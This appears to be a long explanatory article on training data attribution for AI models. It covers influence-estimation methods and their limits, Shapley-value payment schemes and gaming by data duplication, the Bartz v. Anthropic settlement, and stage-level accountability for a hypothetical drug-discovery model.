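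Ai2 indexed this text by sorting every position by the words that follow it, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For each response, the tool finds the longest phrases that also occur word for word in the training data and keeps those with the least common words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by relevance to the prompt and response. Tracing an average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

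Users can check a claim about the Space Needle against web pages that contain the same words, or discover that a seemingly original phrase in a story appeared in fan fiction about hobbits. But the model might have written the same words even if a particular page had not been in its training data, especially if many pages contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she thought the connection made intuitive sense.

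Matching also misses influence that leaves no shared wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming identifiers, such as variable names. OLMoTrace still did well on very short snippets, but in longer ones the new names broke up the matching phrases and the true source no longer ranked first. *DataDignity* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a tool that learns to find source documents. The tool ranked the right document in its top ten about 77 percent of the time in ordinary conditions, but only 24 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model, after words were replaced with synonyms.

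Even a correct match may explain the wrong part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found that 86 percent of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 percent in its decision. A decision is usually too short to contain much copied text, but the matches still don't explain much about why the model decided as it did.

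Resemblance between an output and training data can be a useful clue to influence. In tests on Wikipedia, Berdoz and colleagues found that the single passage chosen by BM25, a standard way of ranking documents by shared words, affected the output more than the one chosen by their own method. Matching is also the natural evidence for a complaint about copying, but it is much weaker evidence that data shaped a new result. A new compound, for example, will usually have no exact match in the training data.

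### Testing the estimates

Researchers can't check an attribution score against the truth for a large model, because finding the truth would mean retraining it. They test methods on small models instead, usually with the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for instance half of it each time.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and measure the output in question.
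3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. The total serves as a prediction of the measurement.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between predictions and measurements. A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its order was no better than chance.

Retraining on the same subset of the training data gives a slightly different model each time, which makes an attribution method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse measured this effect on three small models in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026). For an image classifier, random variation between runs was 3.43 times as large as the variation from changing the data. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

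If λ is this ratio and R the number of retrainings per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). For the image classifier, the measured correlation would be less than half the true one with one retraining per subset, and about 77 percent of it with five. Strictly, the formula applies to ordinary correlation, but Vary and colleagues found that the rank version behaved very similarly. They matched the accuracy of the usual five-retraining test with two to five times fewer retrainings by estimating the random variation and correcting for it.

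A more important limitation of the LDS for assigning credit is that it measures how well a method predicts the average behaviour of models trained in a certain way, whereas a claimant wants to know about the one model that produced the output. A more direct test replays the original run with the same starting parameters and batches, but leaves one example out of the step in which it appeared.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used replays to find out where trajectory methods go wrong. They distinguish errors from misdescribing the training run, errors from approximating its mathematics, and errors from the computer itself, such as rounding. The largest error in describing the run concerned the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Existing formulas assumed a simple rule called SGD, but developers almost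 always train large models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's change separately. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared the two. These are some of the rank correlations with the replayed runs:

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
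| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. The new formula was better in every case, but it still did poorly when the learning rate was high. Most of the remaining error came from treating curved changes as straight lines, as in the example of the mean. The error also built up with every step between the model seeing a training example and the end of training. Examples that a model sees early in a long run are therefore the hardest to trace, which is a problem for people whose writing is used in pretraining.

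Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested the same formula on GPT-2, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and an OLMo model with 7 billion. On GPT-2 its correlation with replayed runs was 0.845, slightly above that of MAGIC, a slower rival method. However, the runs used only 512 short passages in batches of 32, so each lasted 16 steps. The results are encouraging for fine-tuners because they show that attribution can be accurate for a brief round of further training, but they don't show that it would work over an entire pretraining run.

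### Near-duplicates

Data that a model needs can have a leave-one-out effect of zero. If two documents contain the same fact, the model still learns it when either one is removed, so neither has any effect. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves this for a simplified case in which a model masters a category once it has seen one example. If every category has two or more examples, each example has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though removing them all would ruin the model. The Shapley value, which averages an example's effect over every order in which the examples could have arrived, would split the value among the copies.

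The problem also occurs in real models. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), a training record had less influence on how the model handled that same record if the training data also contained near-duplicates of it. Yet the model reproduced these records much more closely than unique ones, with an average overlap score of 0.363 against 0.070. An author whose work is all over the internet could therefore appear to have little influence on a model that can reproduce the work almost word for word. This is a version of the excuse from alternative cause, in which each copy of the work is treated as a reason to ignore the others.

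### Randomness between runs

The same training example can matter a great deal in one run and hardly at all in another. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one digit. Existing methods gave one of those images a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

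One proposal treats influence as a statistical test that compares many models trained with a particular training example to many trained without it. The example counts as influential if the two groups' results differ by more than chance would explain. To avoid so many training runs, the method estimates the answer from the steps of a single run. It has been applied to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

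Randomness also makes it unclear what "more influential" means. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing one always raises the model's accuracy by 0.1 percent, while removing the other raises it by 1 percent but only one time in ten, so the average gain is the same. In a small experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, but removing another had more effect on how widely predictions varied. A chemist trying to make a discovery needs only one good candidate, so data that occasionally leads to a brilliant suggestion may be worth more than data that makes every suggestion slightly better, but a method based on averages would not show this.

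*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) found that results are even less reliable when a model learns by reinforcement from its own attempts at a task. The paper measured how well one method could identify the attempts that had taught a model a behaviour, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The method scored 0.624 on one set of attempts from a trained model, which looked like success, but only 0.526 on a fresh set from the same model, which was indistinguishable from chance.

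### Effects spread over many examples

Some outputs depend slightly on each of many training examples. Berdoz and colleagues trained their models for one extra step on the highest-scoring passages and measured the change in the output's probability. For factual sentences in the Wikipedia model, training on the top passage alone changed the probability by 134 percent, while training on the top 20 together changed it by only 77 percent. For literary prose in the Gutenberg model, the change rose from 98 percent with one passage to 471 percent with 20. They conclude that a model usually picks up a style from many passages. The Gutenberg figures are noisy, since even randomly chosen passages changed the probability by about 40 to 50 percent, but the pattern is plausible.

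When influence is this diffuse, the effect of any one example can be too small to distinguish from the random variation between runs. Grouping examples by source helps somewhat. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models that learn from artificial tables of data, and compared attribution scores for single training tasks with scores for the processes that generated them. The grouped scores were more stable across random seeds and saved versions of the model for all four attribution methods. For influence functions, stability rose modestly, from 0.85 to 0.91. This suggests that a claim on behalf of a whole hospital will usually be easier to support than a claim about one patient's record.

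### No access to the data or the weights

Outsiders usually can't run any of these methods. Gradient methods require the model's weights, and OLMoTrace requires the full training data. Most people who provided the data are outsiders, as are most people harmed by the output.

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well an outsider can trace a model's outputs to its training data without access to the weights. They trained a substitute model, or proxy, on the same data, calculated TRAK scores from it, and used the LDS to measure how well those scores predicted the original's behaviour. For the image classifier ResNet-9, an identical proxy had an LDS of 0.32. A network of the same family with 1.5 percent of the parameters scored 0.21, but a larger network with a less similar design scored only 0.10. For GPT-2, an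 identical proxy scored 0.17, and a version with a third fewer parameters scored almost the same.

Knowing a model's design therefore matters more than matching its size. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also found that training data influences small and large models in consistent ways. Training the proxy to imitate the original's outputs made little difference, so querying a commercial model doesn't help much if its design is unknown. None of these scores is high, and even with an identical proxy, the method only roughly predicted the effect of removing data.

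A GPT-2 model that had not yet trained on the data in question gave slightly better scores than one that had, 0.18 against 0.16. This is a way to save money, as Zhang and colleagues note, but it should also worry anyone who wants to use such scores as proof, because it suggests that they partly reflect which examples are relevant to an output in general, and not what a particular model learned from them.

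All these experiments assumed that the outsider had the complete training data. Zhang and colleagues say attribution fails without it, because the method compares examples within a known set. They expect transparency laws to help, and note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. A hospital might learn from a summary that a developer used medical records, but nobody can calculate an influence score from it.

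### When methods disagree

Different methods often pick out different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods, which used gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as measured by a separate AI model, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then had every method rank 1,000 documents from each dataset.

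Methods that used different kinds of information mostly disagreed. The correlation between rankings based on gradients and rankings based on text similarity was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also ran a less demanding test, which measured how often one method's scores for two documents predicted which of the two another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. When the two methods were of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65 percent only for pairs that combined a method based on shared words with one based on text similarity. The pattern was much the same in all seven models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one of them.

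Similar methods agreed better on the more lenient test, but not always on the full ranking. Plain gradient similarity and influence functions differ only in the use of the Hessian, and one could predict the other's choices between pairs, yet their rankings were almost uncorrelated. The more lenient test may overstate their agreement, because it fits a new predictor for each output, and that predictor can learn that one ranking is the reverse of the other. Two methods could then count as agreeing even if they ranked data providers in opposite orders.

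Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Word matching often favoured documents that shared a stock instruction with the output, while gradients and text similarity tended to find documents with a similar structure or type of answer. But the disagreement also lets each side in a dispute choose its evidence. A data provider can report whichever method ranks its data highest, and a developer can respond with one that ranks the same data near the bottom. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could use the findings in their paper to choose methods this way.

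The parties should agree on a method, and on what it should measure, before anyone sees the results. If they want to know what would have happened without the data, they should prefer the method that best predicts the results of retraining models like the one in dispute. *From Behavior to Provenance* points out that two methods can each be repeatable and still disagree with each other, so repeatability is not enough. Agreement between methods is not proof either, because two gradient methods can share the same mistaken assumption about the optimiser. If the best available method has a correlation of only 0.2 or 0.3 with the truth, it might justify a closer look at a provider's data but would be a poor basis for deciding who gets credit.

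### The compound example

Hospital C wants to know whether its assay data led to the compound. Firm B is in the best position to find out, because it has A's base model, C's records and any other chemistry data it used. B can fine-tune the base model again without C's records and compare the results, which takes far less compute than repeating A's pretraining.

Suppose B fine-tunes 20 models with C's records and 20 without, using different seeds, and gives each one E's prompt 1,000 times. On average, the models with the records propose the compound 12 times and the others propose it 3 times. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, C can fairly say that its data made the compound about four times as likely, but not that the compound would never have appeared otherwise. The result also depends on which outcome B counts. If the models without C's data often proposed a different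 compound that worked equally well, C's data would have contributed a lot to this molecule but little to finding a drug.

If B can't run 40 rounds of fine-tuning, it can calculate influence scores for C's records from the original run. Fine-tuning runs are often short and use low learning rates, and Deng and colleagues got their best results under those conditions. B should still check the total by removing all the records together at least once, because separate effects don't add up reliably. If B had also used another hospital's tests of the same substances, removing either hospital's records alone might change nothing, and B would have to remove both sets to see that the measurements mattered.

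C can do much less by itself. Because A released its base model, C could fine-tune a copy on its own records and see whether the model became more likely to produce the compound. An increase would show that the records could have led to the compound, but C couldn't show that they did without B's other data. Text matching wouldn't help much even if B published everything, since the assay data consists of measurements and the compound is new. E and the patients have only D's product, so they can't test anything.

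The patients also want to know whether the model recommended a dangerous compound because C's data contained no toxicity results. Better access would not let them find out, because attribution methods score only examples that were in the training data. To estimate the effect of the gap, B would have to obtain toxicity results, add them to the training data and see whether the retrained model still proposed the compound.

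## Turning influence into shares and payments

Even if everyone knew exactly how much each provider's data had affected a model, they would still have to decide how much to pay each provider. An influence score estimates what would happen if the training data changed, whereas a share is a fraction of a sum of money, so shares can't be negative and must add up to the whole.

Influence scores can be negative because some data makes a model worse. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) valued the texts used to train a small GPT-2 model and found that about 16 percent had negative values, even though theataset they came from, the Pile, had already been cleaned several times. Nobody expects the owners of those texts to pay the developer, so the obvious fix is to count negative scores as zero, but the payments can then add up to more than the model is worth. If three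 providers score 70, 50 and −20, the model is worth 100, but paying the first two in full would cost 120. Scaling their payments down to about 58 and 42 brings the total back to 100, but makes them bear the cost of the third provider's bad data.

The scores may also fail to add up when they are all positive. Suppose a developer can train a model on data from three providers, A, B and C (not the parties in the compound example). A and B hold the same data, and C holds data that complements it.

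| Data used | Value of the model |
|---|---|
| A, B or both | 60 |
| C alone | 10 |
| C with A, B or both | 100 |

The leave-one-out effects are 0 for A and B, because each duplicates the other, and 40 for C. Paying by these effects would leave 60 of the 100 unassigned and give A and B nothing, though the model would be worth only 10 without their data. If B had never existed, the effects would be 90 for A and 40 for C, a total of 130, which is more than the model is worth.

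### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group produces together. Applied to data providers, the method adds them one at a time and measures the value each one's data adds. That value depends on the order, so each provider's credit is its average over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
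| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **30** |

The shares now add up to 100, and A and B get something. For provider i among n providers, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other providers, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of providers in S. The value function v gives the value of a model trained on a group's data, so the second bracket is the value i adds to S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A, the empty group contributes 2/6 × 60 = 20 and the group containing only C contributes 1/6 × 90 = 15. The other two groups contribute nothing because they already include B.

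This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, each of which contains a view about fairness:

| Axiom | In words | What it assumes about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the full value | The parties in the calculation deserve all of it between them |
| Symmetry | Parties that add the same value to every group get the same share | Cost, effort, consent and who came first don't matter |
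| Null player | A party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing | Using someone's data creates no debt unless the data helps |
| Linearity | A party's share of two tasks together is the sum of its shares of each | What a party deserves for one task doesn't depend on the other |

Wang and colleagues argue that this uniqueness removes the uncertainty about which attribution framework to use, but this holds only for people who accept all four axioms, and there are good reasons not to. For example, the symmetry axiom would give B the same 35 even if B had stolen the data from A.

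Efficiency is the most consequential of the four because someone has to decide who is included in the calculation. The example so far gives the developer nothing. If the developer joins as a fourth party and the data is worthless without it, the developer gets 57.5, C gets 17.5, and A and B get 12.5 each. The providers' total falls by more than half. C overtakes A and B because it can still add 40 when it arrives last, while A and B each add value only when they arrive before the other, and in many of those orders the developer isn't there yet.

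### Gaming by duplication

If A, in the example with three providers, registers its data a second time under another name, there are four parties, and three of them have the same data. C adds 10 in the quarter of orders where it arrives first and 40 in the rest, so it gets 32.5 on average. The three copies split the remaining 67.5 and get 22.5 each. A's total rises from 35 to 45, while B's falls from 35 to 22.5. If A registered nine times, it would get about 56 and B about 6, even though the model would be the same.

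Data is unusually easy to game in this way because copying it costs almost nothing. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes a simpler case in which two sellers of identical data each get half the money, until one copies its data once and gets two-thirds. The paper concludes that Shapley's idea of fairness is inadequate for goods that people can copy freely, and adds a requirement that sellers should not earn more by copying their data.

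*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested the problem on a small, real model. An honest party had images of the handwritten digits 0 and 8, and a second party had 2s and 8s. They pooled their data to train a classifier for all three digits. When the second party added as many as four replicas of itself, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. The paper addressed this by replacing accuracy with a different value function, which gave the two sides equal totals.

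Another remedy is to replace the Shapley value, which gives equal weight to every order of the parties, with the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every group of other parties. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that parties can't gain by copying their data under the Banzhaf value or the leave-one-out effect, but can under the Shapley value. The proof covers cases in which each addition is worth less as the pool of data grows. Our example isn't such a case, since C adds more after A than alone, but A still gains nothing from its first copy under the Banzhaf value, because it gets 37.5 in total with either one registration or two.

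Banzhaf values don't add up to the value of the model. They total 107.5 before A copies its data and 92.5 afterwards. If the developer scales them to total 100, A's share rises from about 35 to about 41, so A again gains by copying. Copying also halves B's unscaled value, which A might welcome if they are competitors.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving priority to the oldest source when several match an output. This removes the reason to make copies, if someone can date the sources reliably. It also abandons symmetry. If A and B each paid for the same laboratory tests, and A finished a week earlier, B would get nothing. This seems reasonable for a distinctive plot or turn of phrase, where the later version is probably a copy, but much less so for measurements that anyone could make independently.

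### From Data Shapley to a single training run

In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the Shapley value to machine learning under the name Data Shapley. Each training example is a party, and the value of a group of examples is the performance of a model trained on them. Calculating the shares exactly requires a model for every possible group. Three providers can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and thirty can form more than a billion. A training set may contain billions of examples.

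Researchers therefore estimate the average from a sample of random orders, but even this takes so much retraining that it has worked only for very small models. Wang and colleagues add that the estimates are unstable when training involves randomness. They also note that the estimates, like the linear datamodeling score, describe an average model instead of a particular one.

An alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, calculates values while the model trains. The developer first picks test text. At each training step, the value of a group of examples is how far the model's loss on the test text would fall if the developer updated the weights using only that group. Because Shapley values are linear, the developer can calculate each example's Shapley value at each step and add these up over the run.

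To avoid trying every group at every step, Wang and colleagues approximate the change in loss. In the simplest version, an example's contribution to one step is

η × ∇ℓ_test · ∇ℓ_example

where η is the learning rate and the dot product measures how far the two gradients point the same way. This equals an idealised version of TracIn, the method that adds up gradient similarities over a run. It ignores interactions between examples, so two copies in the same step each get full credit. A second version adds a term for interactions, which reduces the credit of examples that resemble others in the step.

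On GPT-2, the simple version ran at nearly the speed of ordinary training, and the second version took about twice as long. The simple version's estimates of the change in loss at each step were generally within 10 percent of the true change, and the second version's were within 4 percent. When Wang and colleagues removed all the texts with negative values and retrained, the model reached the same loss in about 25 percent fewer steps. This is good evidence that the values distinguish helpful from harmful data, but it doesn't test whether one provider deserves twice as much as another.

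These in-run methods also give up part of the Shapley value's appeal, because they follow the order in which the data actually arrived instead of averaging over every possible order. If A's record came early in training and B's identical record came much later, the model would probably learn less from B's, and B could get less for the same data.

Wang and colleagues built their formulas for SGD, a simple training rule. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derived a version for Adam, a close relative of AdamW. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, training with it ran at about 95 percent of normal speed, and its scores had a correlation above 0.99 with examples' true effects on single training steps. Errors can build up over many steps, however, and Ding and colleagues did not check the total scores for a full run against retraining.

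They also estimated Shapley values by retraining the same model on the same data, once with SGD and once with Adam. The correlation between the two sets of values was only about 0.06. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because such estimates are unstable. If most of it is real, a provider's payment could depend on the choice of optimizer, which the provider had no part in and may never hear about.

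### What counts as value

The Shapley formula takes the value function as given, so whoever chooses that function largely decides the shares. Suppose the 60, 10 and 100 in the example are scores on a test, and the developer has a buyer who will pay 100 for any model that scores high enough:

| What the buyer pays for | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point on the test | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| A score of at least 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
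| A score of at least 90 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

The data and the model are the same in every row. C gets nothing if the buyer is easy to please, because either A or B alone is good enough, and two-thirds if the buyer is demanding, because A and B can't reach 90 without C.

The choice of test matters just as much. When Wang and colleagues valued the Pile by how well GPT-2 predicted a mathematical text, arXiv papers accounted for a far larger share of the value than of the data, while the value of general web pages settled at about zero. A test on everyday conversation would presumably have favoured other providers. In-run methods make this choice harder because the developer has to pick the test before training starts, or save copies of the model during training and calculate rougher values later.

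Two ways of measuring influence on a single output can give different answers. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, developed a way to measure the influence of training images on an image generator's output. To test it, they removed the training images it ranked highest, retrained the generator and measured how much its pictures changed compared with removing random images. On this test, 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. On a set of small photographs, their method scored 0.835 when it tracked changes in the model's output, but 0.757 when it tracked changes in the training loss. The second score is lower because an image can affect the loss without much changing the pictures the model generates.

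Someone also has to decide how much money a fall in loss is worth, and there is no reason to think that halving a model's errors doubles its revenue. Providers who agree to payment by Shapley value therefore still have to agree on the value function, which largely determines how much each of them is paid.

### A flat sum per book

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading pirated books, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest copyright class settlement in US history. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives each claimed book on an agreed list an equal share of the fund, after costs, regardless of the book's length or how much it influenced the answers of Anthropic's model, Claude.

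The list contains 482,460 books, and by mid-April rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3 percent. The court estimated about $3,000 per book before fees and costs, but claimants will get slightly more than that even after deductions. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains one reason, which is that the whole fund goes to claimants, so unclaimed books raise the payment for the rest. The other is that the court cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, or 6.8 percent of the fund, according to the Authors Guild.

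According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November and would cover about 70 percent of each award. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that payments began that week at $2,203.56 per book, which implies a full award of about $3,150. The rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit of $450 million. Anthropic's IPO in November made that deposit due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

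Dividing the money among books was easier than splitting each book's share between its author and publisher. The two can follow their contract or, except for educational books, accept a default split, which Faisal gives as half each for traditionally published books. If they can't agree, a court-appointed official makes a final decision. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) describes a growing number of disputes. Kim Pawlak, the head of a textbook authors' association, asked the court to recognise that claiming is a heavier burden for authors than for publishers, who have more resources.

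The price is weak evidence of what a book is worth to a model. The court compared it with the damages authors might have won at trial, and noted that $3,000 is four times the usual legal minimum of $750. It did not consider how much Anthropic gained from each book. The owners gave up claims over past piracy and copying, but kept any claims over the models' outputs or over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Some authors told NPR that the sum is small compensation for a large and continuing threat (Veltman, 2026, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*).

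The threshold for receiving an equal share was also strict. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners of unregistered books objected, but the court overruled them because they were not part of the case. Faisal reports that the authors accused Anthropic of downloading more than seven million books, so fewer than 7 percent of those are on the list, though duplicates may explain part of the gap.

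A flat sum is cheap to administer and hard to dispute. The court estimated that administration would cost about $15 million, or 1 percent of the fund, and nobody needed access to Anthropic's models. But a flat sum is even easier to game than the Shapley value. If A, B and C split 100 equally and A registered twice, A's share would rise from 33 to 50. The settlement avoids this because it deals with the past and its list of works is closed. A permanent scheme on the same terms would reward people for splitting a long book into ten short ones, or for using a model to write a thousand more.

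### Licence pools and royalties

In a licence pool, rightsholders bargain as a group and then divide the proceeds among themselves. Wührl and colleagues describe a deal between ProRata, which runs an AI "answer engine", and an organisation representing 99 percent of the Danish news industry. The financial terms are private, but ProRata advertises that it shares 50 percent of its revenue with the publishers whose content it uses. ProRata can see which articles were used because its product looks them up when it answers a question, but a pool for training data would not have that record.

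The Shapley value helps explain why providers might want to join a pool. When A, B and C each bargained separately with the developer, they got a total of 42.5. If they act as one party, neither side can produce anything without the other, so the formula gives each side 50. The providers gain because the developer can no longer play A and B off against each other. The match with ProRata's figure is a coincidence, and the pool would still need a rule for dividing its 50.

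Individual creators may have little say in that rule. Wührl and colleagues count at least 26 deals in which publishers or platforms licensed content to AI companies, often without the creators' consent. They also observe that the Danish agreement may not reflect individual journalists' interests. A pool can therefore strengthen data providers as a group while leaving the people who wrote the material with little.

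Music seems well suited to royalties based on attribution because the industry already pays for each use of a song. A user would pay to generate a track, software would score the recordings in the training data for their influence on it, and the service would divide part of the fee among the recordings' owners in proportion to the scores. The process has to be fast and cheap because each track might earn only a few cents.

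Speed may no longer be the main obstacle. Liu, Serrà and colleagues, most of whom work at Sony, trained a faster tool to imitate their attribution method. It can trace a picture in milliseconds, less time than the generator takes to make it, and it scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on the retraining test. They tested it only on images, but the approach might also work for music generators that operate in a similar way.

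The scores are still a poor basis for proportional payment. The fast tool learned to rank training images, not to measure how much more one mattered than another. The slower method discards the size of each gradient because this improves its rankings. Like the method of Berdoz and colleagues, it also ignores the direction of an example's effect. A service could pay the owners of the ten highest-scoring recordings, but it would have to choose the amounts arbitrarily. Liu, Serrà and colleagues urge caution about using their estimates to allocate compensation. They warn that scores alone do not prove copying or a right to payment, and that people should weigh them alongside independent evidence and context.

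Wang and colleagues are more willing to base payment on influence. They had GPT-4 write new texts on the same topics as training texts but with almost none of the same words. Ranked by influence, the original texts still came around 140th out of roughly 320,000, whereas a ranking by shared words put them around 21,000th. They conclude that some owners should get royalties even when an output doesn't resemble their work. The experiment shows that influence can survive without visible copying, but whether such influence deserves payment is a moral and legal question. People have always learned from books without owing their authors a share of what they later wrote.

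### Letting the parties choose

Wührl and colleagues, who first published their framework in February 2026, think no single method of attribution can suit everyone. A novelist may want money, while an academic may be happy for a model to use a paper free of charge as long as it cites it. They propose that the people affected negotiate the rule for each use in three steps:

1. Identify who has a stake in a particular use, such as checking facts or writing fiction. This includes creators, users, and the publishers, platforms and AI companies between them.
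2. Agree on what attribution should achieve, for example income, recognition or a way to check claims.
3. Decide what to attribute, such as a claim, a character or a style, and by what criterion.

The parties can choose among three kinds of criterion: the output's similarity to a work, the work's causal influence on the output, or any use of the work in building or running the model. The first two are familiar from training data attribution. The third violates the null player axiom, since it entitles people to payment or acknowledgment even when their data made no difference. It is the easiest of the three to apply if developers disclose their data, but almost impossible to apply if they don't.

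Parties can also combine criteria. Wührl and colleagues imagine a service for fiction writers that gives every author in the training data a licence fee and a public acknowledgment. If the model suggests something close to a rare element of an existing story, such as an unusual plot, the user sees an alert naming the author, who receives a tiny payment. The author receives a larger payment if the user adopts the idea. Authors earn nothing for common metaphors or grammar corrections. Users would pay more for the service, but they would know when they were borrowing and could prove which ideas were their own.

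This approach openly addresses people's disagreement about what deserves payment, which the axioms obscure. Its weakness is that a negotiated rule reflects the negotiators' bargaining power. Wührl and colleagues accept this, and say that even reliable measures of data's value would not correct the imbalance between individuals and large companies. They compare the negotiation to the long struggle for labour rights and expect weaker groups to organise and renegotiate. Users may find this hardest because they are the largest and least organised group. People who don't know that a model learned from their data can't negotiate at all.

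### The compound example

Suppose firm B decides to pay for the data behind its chemistry model, and hospital C asks for its share. In the fine-tuning comparison, models proposed the compound 12 times in 1,000 attempts when fine-tuned with C's records and 3 times when fine-tuned without them. B also needs to know how often models propose it when fine-tuned only on C's records. Suppose they do so 5 times, and A's base model never does.

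The leave-one-out effects are 9 for C's records and 7 for the rest of the chemistry data, which add up to 16, more than the total of 12. The Shapley value gives C's records 7 and the rest 5, so C would get 58 percent of the money. But this treats the rest of the data as one party. If B counted its twenty other suppliers separately, C's share could change, as the three providers' shares did when the developer joined.

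Other rules would give C a very different share. If C supplied 2,000 of B's 50,000 records and B paid a flat sum per record, C would get 4 percent. Under a similarity rule, C would probably get nothing. C might also get much less than 58 percent if B counted every useful drug the models proposed, not just this compound.

All these percentages apply only to the money B sets aside for data. B earns fees from its model, but the drug's profits go to whoever owns the patent. Neither the Shapley value nor a flat rate obliges that owner to pay anyone. C would have been in a much stronger position if it had negotiated a rule and a claim on later profits before handing over its records.

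## Separating the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment

Data providers are not a model's only contributors. In the compound example, firms A and B each ran a stage of training and chose its settings as well as its data, while firm D decided how customers would use the model. Comparing A with B requires measuring the effect of each stage as a whole, and comparing either with D also requires measuring the effect of deployment decisions.

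### Removing a stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, define a stage's effect by imagining a training run that skipped it. The effect is the final model's behaviour minus the behaviour of this counterfactual model:

τ = γ(θ) − γ(θ′)

Here γ is a measure of behaviour (such as the log-probability of a certain answer), θ is the final model's parameters, and θ′ is the parameters of the model that skipped the stage. This is a leave-one-out effect in which a stage is left out instead of a training example. A stage can be any set of updates, from ten steps to the whole of pretraining. Its effect depends on the training settings as well as the data, so the same texts would usually have a smaller effect at a lower learning rate.

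In the counterfactual run, the later stages still take place, but they start from different parameters, so all their updates differ. Finding the true effect of an early stage therefore means repeating every stage that came after it. Only the last stage's effect can be found without any retraining, because the counterfactual model is the version that existed before that stage began.

To avoid retraining, Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect with what they call the Accountability Attribution Score, or AA-Score:

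1. **One update.** Immediately after an update, the real model differs from one that skipped it by exactly that update, which the developer can record. The record includes momentum, a running total of past gradients that the optimiser carries into the next step.
2. **Later updates.** The difference in parameters changes the gradient at the next step, so the next update shrinks or enlarges the difference. In a model with one parameter and no momentum, a difference d becomes (1 − ηH)d, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss. If η is 0.1 and H is 2, the difference shrinks by a fifth at each step, and about 11 percent of it remains after ten steps. If H is −2, it grows to about six times its original size. The full formula uses a matrix that also tracks momentum and weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero.
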